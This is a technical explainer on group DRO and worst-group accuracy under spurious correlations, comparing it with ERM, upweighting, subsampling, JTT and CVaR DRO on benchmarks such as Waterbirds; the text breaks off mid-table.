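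For waterbirds on land, $1/p_g$ is about 86, so an average training loss of 0.001 guarantees a loss of at most 0.086 on that group. The bound goes to zero as the average does, so a network that ERM has trained to near-zero loss is also close to optimal for the group DRO objective on the training set.

The network thus failed to generalise on waterbirds on land. It correctly classified all 56 training images in this group but only 60% of the 642 test images, a gap of 40 points. Its average accuracy across all groups fell by 2.7 points from training to test.

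With a strong penalty, the network can no longer fit every training image, so the two objectives lead to different compromises. ERM sacrifices accuracy on the images that affect the average least. In its worst training group, waterbirds on land, it classified 20 of the 56 images correctly (35.7%), and only 4 after one epoch. Group DRO can't do this, because a neglected group would become the one it has to improve. It kept accuracy at 97.5% or more on every training group, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test set.

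In the penalised group DRO network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and 1.0 for the largest. The smallest group's test accuracy was 84.6%, which puts its training accuracy at 100%, so the network still fitted all 56 training pictures in that group. The penalty helped the network generalise to new pictures of waterbirds on land without making the training pictures hard to fit.

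Zhai and colleagues later gave a mathematical account of why changing the weights may achieve so little without regularisation. Take a linear model, whose output is $\langle \theta, x \rangle$, with more parameters than training examples. With a squared-error loss, each training step changes the parameters by

$$\theta^{(t+1)} - \theta^{(t)} = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \bigl(\langle \theta^{(t)}, x_i \rangle - y_i\bigr)\, x_i$$

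Whatever the weights $q_i^{(t)}$ are, each update is a combination of the training inputs $x_i$, so the total change since the start is too. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every label. Any weighting that eventually fits all the training data must therefore end at the same parameters, and the weights affect only the path and speed of training. In a demonstration, a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, converged to the same parameters under ERM, fixed importance weights and group DRO.

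They extend the result to very wide neural networks and show that a penalty changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to lower training performance substantially. *Contextures* (2025) restates the argument, using group DRO as the example of a method that reweights the data during training. But the theorem for wide networks describes endless training in small steps. Group DRO's 16.9-point advantage under standard conditions suggests that a ResNet-50 trained for 300 epochs can still depend on how its training images were weighted.

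### An allowance for small groups

Because small groups lose more accuracy between training and test, a network with equal training losses on all four groups will probably do worst on the smallest group at test time. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding an allowance to each group's training loss, based on its number of training pictures $n_g$:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{adj}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

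The allowance is a rough estimate of how much higher the group's loss will be on new pictures. The square root comes from learning theory, where many bounds on the difference between training and test loss shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The constant $C$ stands for the network's capacity to overfit. No one knows its value in advance, so they tried whole numbers from 0 to 5 and chose 2, which gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

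With $C = 2$, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Landbirds on land therefore count as the worse of these two groups only when their loss is more than 0.23 higher than the loss on waterbirds on land. The allowance doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it doesn't change what the network learns from any one picture, only how much weight each group gets. Adding these constants to ERM would do nothing, because ERM doesn't compare the groups' losses.

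In the strong-penalty setting, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting the worst-group error rate by more than a third. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Whether the adjustment is worthwhile depends on how common the rare groups will be in use. If they stay as rare as in the training set, the adjusted network makes nearly twice as many mistakes overall.

At $C = 4$, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse, and worst-group accuracy was lower than at $C = 2$. On CelebA, the adjustment added only 1.1 points. There was less to correct because the penalty had already reduced the differences between that dataset's groups, and because its smallest group has 1,387 training pictures.

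### Comparison with upweighting

Upweighting, a form of importance weighting, is a simpler way to help rare groups: it gives them larger weights that stay fixed throughout training. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with this method. They sampled training images from each group with equal probability, so they minimised the average of the four group losses. This is equivalent to group DRO with each group's weight fixed at one quarter.

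For this comparison, they tuned each method's settings, trying three penalty strengths on Waterbirds and stopping at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The figures in brackets are binomial standard deviations.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0% (0.2) | 63.7% (1.9) |
| Upweighting | 95.1% (0.3) | 88.0% (1.3) |
| Group DRO | 93.5% (0.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |

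Upweighting alone gained 24.3 of the 27.7 points by which group DRO beat ERM. The remaining 3.4 points are about two standard errors if we treat the test scores as independent, so they are weak evidence that changing the weights during training helps on Waterbirds. Some of the difference may also come from the group-size allowance, which applies only to group DRO. In the earlier experiments, group DRO without the allowance scored 84.6% and 86.0%, both below upweighting's 88.0%, but those runs did not include a search for the best settings. A tuned group DRO network without the allowance would have made the comparison more informative.

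MultiNLI provides better evidence for changing the weights during training. Upweighting scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%. Groups with the same weight aren't necessarily equally hard to learn. Upweighting seems to have emphasized the rare group too much and lost accuracy on others, whose weights group DRO would have increased as their losses rose.

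There is also a theoretical difference between the methods. If the loss is convex, and some technical conditions hold, then there is always a fixed set of weights for which ordinary weighted training has the group DRO solution among its best solutions. For non-convex losses there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues show this with an example of two training points and a choice between models like these:

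| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO picks model C. If point 1 has a weight of $w$ and point 2 has a weight of $1 - w$, the weighted loss is $1 - w$ for model A, $w$ for model B and 0.6 for model C. Either $w$ or $1 - w$ is at most 0.5, so A or B always has a lower weighted loss than C, and no choice of weights leads to the robust solution. This couldn't happen with a convex loss. The model halfway between A and B would then have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point, which is lower than C's on both. With equal weights, its weighted loss would be no higher than that of A or B.

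The example shows that the two methods can differ, but gives little evidence of how often they do for real networks. Sagawa and colleagues note that, under some conditions, there are weights for which the group DRO solution is a stationary point of the weighted loss. Gradient descent could stop at such a point even if better ones exist. A more practical problem is that finding suitable weights is about as hard as solving the group DRO problem itself. Weights based on group size are only a guess, which apparently works well on Waterbirds but badly on MultiNLI.

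### What counts as ERM's score

The experiments contain four different results for ERM on Waterbirds, all from the same kind of network and the same training pictures. How much group DRO appears to help depends on which one a reader takes as the baseline:

| Conditions | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 16.9 points |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 63.3 points |
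| One epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% | 79.3 points |
| Settings tuned for each method | 63.7% | 91.4% | 27.7 points |

The middle two comparisons show how ERM and group DRO respond to the same regularisation. They are poor measures of how much a developer would gain by switching from ERM to group DRO, because a developer who cared about the worst group would not keep an ERM network that scored 6.7% on it. The last row is the fairest comparison because each method has settings that suit it. The paper's summary reports gains of 10 to 40 points, which roughly matches the tuned gains of 11.3 on MultiNLI, 27.7 on Waterbirds and 41.1 on CelebA.

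ERM may be able to exceed even 63.7%, since the search covered only three penalty strengths, each with its own fixed learning rate. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from ERM with a wider search. A paper that reports a large improvement over "ERM on Waterbirds" therefore needs to state how its ERM network was trained and chosen, and readers have reason to doubt a baseline copied from another paper.

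### What the method requires

Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture. Waterbirds already has these labels, because the script that pasted each bird also recorded its background. For ordinary photographs, someone would have to decide which spurious correlations to worry about and then label every picture for them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, regard this as a serious obstacle to practical use. They tried to generate the labels automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that had influenced each prediction, but the tool performed poorly when the features were complex or the group sizes were very unequal.

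The choice of groups matters as much as the labels. If a developer grouped the Waterbirds training images only by bird class, 95% of the images in each group would have matching backgrounds. A classifier that used only the background would then have a worst-group accuracy of 95%, and group DRO would do little to discourage this shortcut.

The groups don't have to be perfect, however. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by replacing the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling. The five attributes and two hair colours gave 64 groups. The network scored 78.9% on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when the training groups were correct and 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty. This is encouraging, but lipstick is a close substitute for gender in celebrity portraits. Each extra yes-or-no attribute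 also doubles the number of groups, and Waterbirds has far fewer pictures than CelebA. With 64 groups, its 4,795 training pictures would average about 75 per group, and some groups would probably be empty.

The experiment also relied on the balanced validation set to choose the penalty, the stopping point and the constant $C$. In a separate comparison, Delzer and Bender kept the validation data as skewed as the training data and found that they could no longer choose settings reliably. They used group DRO to correct networks that had already learned a shortcut rather than to train networks from scratch, so their results don't directly test the procedure described here.

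Another drawback of focusing on high losses is that a few mislabelled or very unusual examples can dominate the worst case, as *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out. Averaging losses within groups gives some protection, but not much when a group has only 56 pictures.

Some later uses of group DRO do not require anyone to label the groups. Developers of language models have used it to decide how much text from each source to include in training, with the already known sources as the groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) forms groups during training according to how often the model solves each problem, which is easy to measure because the answers can be checked. The background of a photograph is not easy to determine unless someone has labelled it or it can be inferred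 from the network's mistakes.

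## Larger models and balanced data

In the original experiment, group DRO worked best when a strong penalty or early stopping kept the network from fitting its training pictures too closely. A small model is limited in a similar way because it has too few parameters to memorise many pictures. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues therefore varied model size in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). Their larger models made fewer mistakes on average but more on the worst group. When they discarded most of the training pictures, larger models made fewer mistakes on the worst group than smaller ones did.

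### Worst-group accuracy as the model grows

They started with a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, which they took already pretrained on ImageNet and did not train further. It turns each Waterbirds picture into a list of numbers $x$. They multiplied this list by a random matrix $W$ and replaced negative results with zero, which gave $m$ new features:

$$z = \max(0,\, Wx), \qquad z \in \mathbb{R}^m$$

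A logistic regression then classified the bird from $z$. It multiplies each feature by an adjustable weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training changes only these weights, so $m$ is effectively the size of the model. The experiments covered sizes from 1 to 10,000. A model is overparameterised when it is larger than necessary to fit every training picture.

The training loss gave all four groups equal weight, like the upweighting in the original experiment. A model with only 90 features had the highest worst-group accuracy, 73.4%, and correctly classified 82.3% of the training pictures in its worst group. No model that fitted every training picture had a worst-group accuracy above 57.6%. These large models did worst on waterbirds on land, although they had correctly classified all 56 training examples in that group. Average accuracy still improved with model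 size.

Small models were not robust without the weighting. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the same models with ERM, worst-group accuracy stayed close to 56% at every size, while average accuracy rose to 95.8% at 6,000 features.

### Why memorising the exceptions is cheap

A large model can fit all 4,795 training pictures in many ways. It could classify the 4,555 matched pictures by their backgrounds and memorise the 240 mismatched ones by incidental details, or it could classify by the bird and memorise the pictures in which its bird features point to the wrong class. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours whichever solution requires less memorising. Under this hypothesis, training favours classifying by background if the bird features fail on more than 240 pictures, or 5% of the training set.

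A small model can't memorise the 240 training images whose backgrounds don't match the bird. With equal group weights, those images get half the weight in the training loss, so the model has to recognise the bird itself to keep its loss low.

To explain why training would avoid memorising, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a simplified dataset. Each example has a label $y$ and a background $a$, both either $+1$ or $-1$, and the model sees three kinds of features:

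$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right)$$

The first is a noisy measurement of the bird, and the second is a noisy measurement of the background. The $N$ noise features contain no information about either, but they differ between examples, so a model can use them to memorise individual examples.

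If a linear model can fit all the training data, logistic regression without a penalty ends up at the maximum-margin classifier. Apart from its scale, this is the model with the smallest weights that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

$$\min_{w} \; \lVert w \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for all } i$$

The group weights don't appear in this formula, so giving the mismatched examples more weight doesn't change the final model. Zhai and colleagues found the same for the squared-error loss.

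Memorising makes the weights larger, and a simple case shows by how much. Suppose the background feature has no noise, and the model gives it a weight of 1 and ignores the bird. Every matched example then scores exactly 1, as required, while every mismatched example scores $-1$ and has to gain 2 points from its noise features. With very many noise features, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. Adding $\alpha\, y_i\, x_{\text{noise},i}$ to the weights raises the score of example $i$ by $\alpha \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ and barely affects any other example. A gain of 2 points thus requires $\alpha = 2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, which adds $4/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared size of the weights. For $n_{\text{min}}$ mismatched examples, the total is

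$$\lVert w_{\text{background}} \rVert_2^2 \;\approx\; 1 + \frac{4\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

A model that ignores the background has to memorise examples from all four groups, because the bird measurement can be misleading in any of them. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the squared size of its weights is at least proportional to the total number of examples $n$:

$$\lVert w_{\text{bird}} \rVert_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

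for some constant $\gamma > 0$. If $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, for instance, the bird measurement has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples. In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, that would be about 760 examples to memorise, compared with 240 for the background rule. These counts are only a rough guide to the size of the weights, since some examples take more memorising than others.

### When the argument holds

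The main theorem states that a large enough model will have a worst-group error of at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. It requires all of the following:

- at least $1 - 1/2001$ of the training examples, or 99.95%, are matched
- there are at least 100 mismatched examples
- the bird measurement is noisy, with $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \ge 1$
- the background measurement is very precise, with $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \le 1/(16 \log 100\, n_{\text{maj}})$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of matched examples
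- the noise features are not too large, with $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$

A model without noise features can't memorise its training examples. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such a model gets a worst-group error below one quarter on one dataset where 99.95% of examples are matched and the background is measured without noise, if the training set is large enough and the groups have equal weight.

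Waterbirds is far from meeting these conditions. Only 95% of its training pictures are matched, and if 99.95% were, there would be about two exceptions. The first two conditions together require at least 200,100 training examples. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but doesn't prove that it explains the Waterbirds results.

Simulations produced the same pattern under milder conditions. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them matched, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. Increasing model size did no harm when the background information was removed, when the matched and mismatched groups were equally large, or when the background features were noisier than the core features.

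The argument also assumes that the background is the less noisy of the two cues, but Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true of real data. A rule based on the bird might be very accurate but more complex, and training might avoid it because of its complexity rather than noise. For Waterbirds, the assumption is more plausible with fixed ResNet-18 features, which may lack the detail to tell some birds apart, than with a network that can improve its features during training.

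Regularisation also changes the result. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, larger models with equal group weights no longer did worse on Waterbirds, and seemed to do better. On CelebA, a small model was still best. The finding that larger models do worse on Waterbirds therefore applies to models trained with little or no penalty until they fit all the training data.

### Larger pretrained networks

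Developers who want a larger model usually choose a larger pretrained network instead of adding random features to a fixed one. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested networks of different sizes with ordinary training and no group weights. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. Size made little difference for networks trained from scratch.

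This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which larger size hurt only the models with equal group weights. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment with ERM, worst-group error stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 features. A larger pretrained network probably also has better features for recognising birds, whereas random combinations of the same ResNet-18 features add no new information about the picture.

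In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested six sizes of a newer network, ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. Larger networks had higher worst-group accuracy, provided that training balanced the two classes suitably. On Waterbirds, the improvement continued well past the size at which the network fitted every training picture. Developers therefore have little reason to choose a small pretrained network to improve worst-group accuracy.

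### Subsampling and reweighting

If models rely on the background because it leaves few exceptions to memorise, removing pictures whose background matches the bird should reduce that reliance. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by randomly discarding pictures until every group was as small as the smallest. On this reduced set, larger models had better average and worst-group accuracy. The large models matched or beat the best small models trained on all the data. On CelebA, for example, worst-group error was 15.1% for a large model trained on 3.4% of the data and 25.6% for a small model trained on all of it with equal group weights. Their average errors were almost the same.

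Idrissi and colleagues turned this into a broader comparison. Subsampling randomly discards pictures once, before training starts. Reweighting, like the upweighting in the original experiment, draws some pictures more often than others. Either method can balance the two classes, which requires only the ordinary labels, or the four groups, which requires group labels. The table shows the results for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, with standard deviations over five runs. The picture counts and shares of mismatched pictures are calculated from the group sizes.

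| Method | Pictures available | Mismatched share during training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4,795 | 5% | 85.5 ± 1.0% |
| Subsampling by class | 2,226 | 5% | 82.4 ± 1.7% |
| Reweighting by class | 4,795 | 5% | 86.1 ± 0.7% |
| Subsampling by group | 224 | 50% | 89.1 ± 1.1% |
| Reweighting by group | 4,795 | 50% | 87.6 ± 1.6% |
| Group DRO | 4,795 | varies | 87.1 ± 3.4% |

Balancing the classes doesn't remove the link between class and background. Subsampling by class also cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, which leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues blame this loss for the low worst-group accuracy they got with this method. As a compromise, they suggest discarding landbirds until there are two for every waterbird, then drawing equally from both classes. This scored 81.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 79.9% for drawing equally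 from the full set, a difference too small to show which is better.

Subsampling by group keeps 56 pictures from each group, or 224 of 4,795. It discards the other 95.3% of the training set, including 128 of the 184 landbirds on water. The background then no longer predicts the class. A model that used the background would have to memorise 112 of the 224 pictures, compared with about 36 for a model that used a bird measurement with the wrong sign 16% of the time. Reweighting by group also stops the background from predicting the class in an average batch, but it keeps all 4,555 matched pictures in the training set. A model that uses the bird still has to fit every one of them to reach zero training error.

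Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, offer another explanation, based on outliers. A maximum-margin classifier puts its boundary midway between the classes' closest training examples, and a larger sample usually contains more extreme examples. The largest of 56 random draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 3,498 is about 3.6. If one class is much larger, its extreme examples push the boundary towards the smaller class, so the classifier misclassifies more new examples of the smaller class. A much larger group within a class can tilt the boundary in a similar way. Discarding data until the sizes are equal removes this imbalance.

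On this account, subsampling doesn't help if the data have a sharp limit, as in a uniform distribution, because large and small samples both contain points near that limit. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove their results for linear classifiers. Both mechanisms could operate in the same model.

### Comparison with group DRO and the cost of tuning

Subsampling by group scored two points higher than group DRO on Waterbirds, but group DRO's scores varied by more than that between runs. Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on Waterbirds among the three methods that use group labels in training. On MultiNLI, group DRO was clearly better, at 78.0% against 68.9% for subsampling by group. The researchers suggest that MultiNLI's spurious words appear in too few sentence pairs to dominate training, so full balancing discards a lot of useful data for little benefit.

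Matching group DRO with only 224 pictures is still remarkable. Because the network is pretrained, it may need only a few examples to tell the two classes apart. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmark tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the additional data. In either case, a high score on Waterbirds is weak evidence that a complex training method is needed.

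Subsampling by group also takes less computing time to tune than group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues ran each method 250 times on Waterbirds alone, with five runs for each of 50 combinations of settings, and each run lasted 360 epochs. An epoch has 224 pictures with subsampling by group and 4,795 with group DRO, about 21 times as many. Across all four of their datasets, the typical epoch took 5 minutes with subsampling by group and 39 minutes with group DRO.

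A search is also less likely to go wrong with subsampling. The five best combinations for subsampling by group scored between 87.9% and 89.1% on Waterbirds, while those for ERM scored between 79.4% and 85.6%. Idrissi and colleagues also tested the methods without early stopping and with only a weak weight penalty. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling by group, 10.3 for group DRO and 12.0 for reweighting by group. The theory of large models would predict this, since reweighting changes the final model only if something keeps the model from fitting every picture.

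With early stopping, reweighting becomes more like subsampling. The best reweighted network on Waterbirds stopped after three epochs. If a group has $N$ pictures and training draws $k$ times from it with replacement, the expected number of different pictures it draws is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right)$$

Three balanced epochs draw about 3,600 times from each group. These draws cover about 64% of the 3,498 pictures of landbirds on land, and the network never trains on the rest. Each of the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land is drawn about 64 times.

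Subsampling takes little compute, but someone still has to label the groups in the validation set, because all these methods, including ERM, used those labels to choose their settings.

### Same group counts, different results

The proportions of the four groups in the training set matter a great deal for worst-group accuracy. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 40% of the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was 58.2% when they chose the pictures at random within each class, and 83.3% when they made the groups as equal as the available pictures allowed.

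But Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that sets with identical group counts can produce different results. They rated each picture's difficulty by how far a trained network's predicted probabilities were from the correct answer. In small group-balanced sets, choosing the most difficult pictures from each group led to lower worst-group accuracy than choosing the easiest or choosing at random. They note that mislabelled and highly unusual pictures also tend to be rated as difficult, and these may be of little use for learning to recognise other birds.

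In October 2026, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, made a similar comparison while testing a new way to choose training pictures. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a picture's features as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list tends to correspond to a recurring visual pattern, or "concept", such as a branch or a beak. If $x_i[c]$ is the strength of concept $c$ in picture $i$, the basic method looks for a set $S$ of pictures with a high value of

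$$F(S) = \sum_{c} \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_i[c]\Bigr)$$

The logarithm favors rare concepts. The first unit of a concept adds 0.69 to the total, but the twenty-first adds only 0.05. The full method also credits a picture with concepts found in similar pictures, which makes the method less likely to choose outliers. It doesn't use group labels to choose pictures, but it tends to choose unusual combinations of bird and background because their concepts are rarer.

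Zhang and colleagues used this method to choose 10% of the Waterbirds training set, or about 480 pictures. Of these, 18.8% were mismatched, compared with 4.0% in a random selection. They then built more sets with equal numbers of pictures from each of the four groups, choosing pictures within each group either at random or by favoring hard or easy ones. They also replaced the backgrounds of test pictures to see how often a network classified a bird correctly on all four replacement backgrounds.

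| Selection of 10% of the training set | Mismatched share | Worst-group accuracy | Correct on all four backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Same group counts, difficult pictures | 18.8% | 52.2% | 73.7% |
| Same group counts, random pictures | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Same group counts, easy pictures | 18.8% | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| Chosen by concept | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |

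Matching the group counts raised the worst-group accuracy of random selection by 11.4 points, closing 70% of its 16.3-point gap with concept-based selection. In the background test, it closed 26.6 points of a 28.9-point gap. The group counts therefore seem to explain most of the reduced reliance on backgrounds, but much of the remaining gap in worst-group accuracy may have another cause.

The 4.9-point gap is also somewhat uncertain, since it is slightly less than two standard errors if we treat the scores as independent. The concept-based score also depends on how many similar pictures contribute to a picture's credit. Zhang and colleagues used three. With other numbers between one and twenty, the score ranged from 62.8% to 71.5%, sometimes falling below the 63.7% from random selection with matched counts.

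The difficult pictures are stronger evidence that group proportions don't explain everything. Training on them gave a worst-group accuracy 11.5 points lower than training on random pictures with the same group counts, a gap of more than four standard errors. This may be because a network has to memorise many of the difficult pictures whichever cue it uses, so it learns less from them about recognising birds in general.

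However, none of these sets was balanced. Matching the group counts meant copying the 18.8% share of mismatched pictures rather than raising it to 50%. Idrissi and colleagues' networks reached 89.1% with 224 balanced pictures, fewer than half as many as in these sets, while Zhang and colleagues' own network reached only 80.1% with the full training set. The training settings differed, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that equal groups can make up for having very few pictures. Concept-based selection is more useful to a developer who doesn't know which pictures are mismatched and therefore can't balance the groups.

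## Methods without group labels in training

A network that relies on the background misclassifies many of the mismatched pictures, so its mistakes roughly identify them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues built a training method, JTT, on this idea in *Just Train Twice* (2021). JTT trains without group labels, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds came within five points of group DRO's. But Liu and colleagues used group labels to choose JTT's settings, and later researchers have questioned how much of its success comes from using those labels.

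### Training twice

JTT works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM for $T$ epochs.
2. Collect all the training pictures that it misclassifies. This is the error set $E$.
3. Make a new training set that contains each picture in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other picture once.
4. Train a second network on the new set with ERM.

The second network therefore minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \;+\; \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

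The first network has to stop training early, because a network that fits every training picture leaves the error set empty. If it stops too early, its mistakes are only weakly related to the groups. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for $T$ = 40 to 60 epochs and lower outside that range. Liu and colleagues used 60 epochs, an upweighting factor of 100 and the strong weight penalty from the original experiment.

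### What the first network gets wrong

As in the original experiment, when an ERM network can't fit every training image, it fails to fit the ones that affect its average loss least, and many of these show birds on mismatched backgrounds.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, express this as a formula. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the training pictures have matching backgrounds, and the network's answer follows the background in all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. It then misclassifies a fraction $\epsilon$ of the matched pictures and $1 - \epsilon$ of the mismatched ones, so the mismatched share of its errors is

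$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this is 72%, although only 5% of the training pictures are mismatched.

JTT's real error set on Waterbirds was less concentrated. The approximate counts below are calculated from the rates Liu and colleagues report for each group, and the last column applies their factor of 100.

| Group | Training set | Error set | Share of error set | Share after upweighting |
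|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 1% | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 27% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 19% | 16% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 135 | 53% | 48% |

In about 46% of the error set, the bird and background are mismatched. The set includes nearly all the waterbirds on land but only about a third of the landbirds on water. More than half of the set is waterbirds on water, which the formula doesn't predict. Liu and colleagues suggest that class imbalance causes this by making the network favour "landbird" in doubtful cases.

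When Liu and colleagues removed these matched pictures from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. The counts above suggest why. In the original training set, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have water behind them. After upweighting, the figures are about 75% and 64%, so the background is a weak predictor of the class. Without the extra copies of waterbirds on water, the figures would be about 18% and 64%, and the network could use water as a sign of a landbird.

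The exact pictures in the error set seem to matter much less. Replacing each one with a random picture from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points.

### Results and the 75% claim

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with three other methods that don't use group labels in training, and with group DRO. One of the three, Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side. The first is trained with more weight on easy pictures, and the second with more weight on pictures that are hard for the first.

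| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| CVaR DRO | 96.0% | 75.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 91.2% | 78.0% |
| JTT | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

On Waterbirds, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, gaining 14.1 of the 18.8 points. Liu and colleagues also report 75% as the average over four datasets, but their scores imply 48% on MultiNLI, 81% on CelebA and 95% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which toxic comments more often mention certain demographic groups. They note that balancing the classes does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments, so that dataset is weak evidence for JTT.

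### Why CVaR DRO does worse

CVaR DRO also gives more weight to pictures with a high loss. The name comes from conditional value at risk, a measure used in finance for the average of the worst outcomes. The method minimises the average loss of the fraction $\alpha$ of training pictures with the highest losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i = 1, \;\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

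No group that makes up at least $\alpha$ of the training set can have a higher average loss than the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses, so the method protects all such groups without anyone having to define them. To cover waterbirds on land, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.012. Liu and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on Waterbirds, and 0.2 worked best. At 0.2, the method concentrates on 959 pictures at a time, at least 719 of which have matching backgrounds. Even if those 959 include all 56 waterbirds on land, that group makes up less than 6% of them, compared with 19% of JTT's error set.

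The selected pictures also keep changing, because a picture drops out once the network has learned it. At some points in training, the selection included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues let JTT recompute its error set during the second round of training. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs, 72.1% with updates every 20, 86.8% every 30, and 88.6% every 50. They conclude that keeping the error set fixed is critical, but their results support only the weaker claim that frequent updates are harmful, since the two slowest schedules did at least as well as the fixed set.

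### A stronger ERM baseline

The gap that JTT closes depends on how well ERM does. ERM scored 60.0% in the original experiment, without tuning or early stopping. Liu and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point of their ERM network by worst-group validation accuracy and got 72.6%. Idrissi and colleagues reached their 85.5% with the same criterion and a much wider search.

They gave JTT an equally wide search, and it scored 85.6% on Waterbirds. The gap between ERM and group DRO there was only 1.6 points, and JTT closed almost none of it. Across the four datasets that Liu and colleagues used, ERM averaged 73.5%, JTT 74.1% and group DRO 80.5%, so JTT closed about 9% of the gap. Sampling equally from both classes, which also needs no group labels in training, averaged 76.2%. JTT has two more settings to tune than ERM, and its epochs took nearly twice as long.

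The tuned ERM network used no group labels during training. Its higher score came from trying many settings and keeping the network that had the highest accuracy on its worst validation group.

### Choosing settings without group labels

Liu and colleagues tested how much their own method depends on this kind of selection. They tuned three methods again, this time for average validation accuracy, and measured worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds:

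| Method | Tuned for worst group | Tuned for average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 13.9 points |
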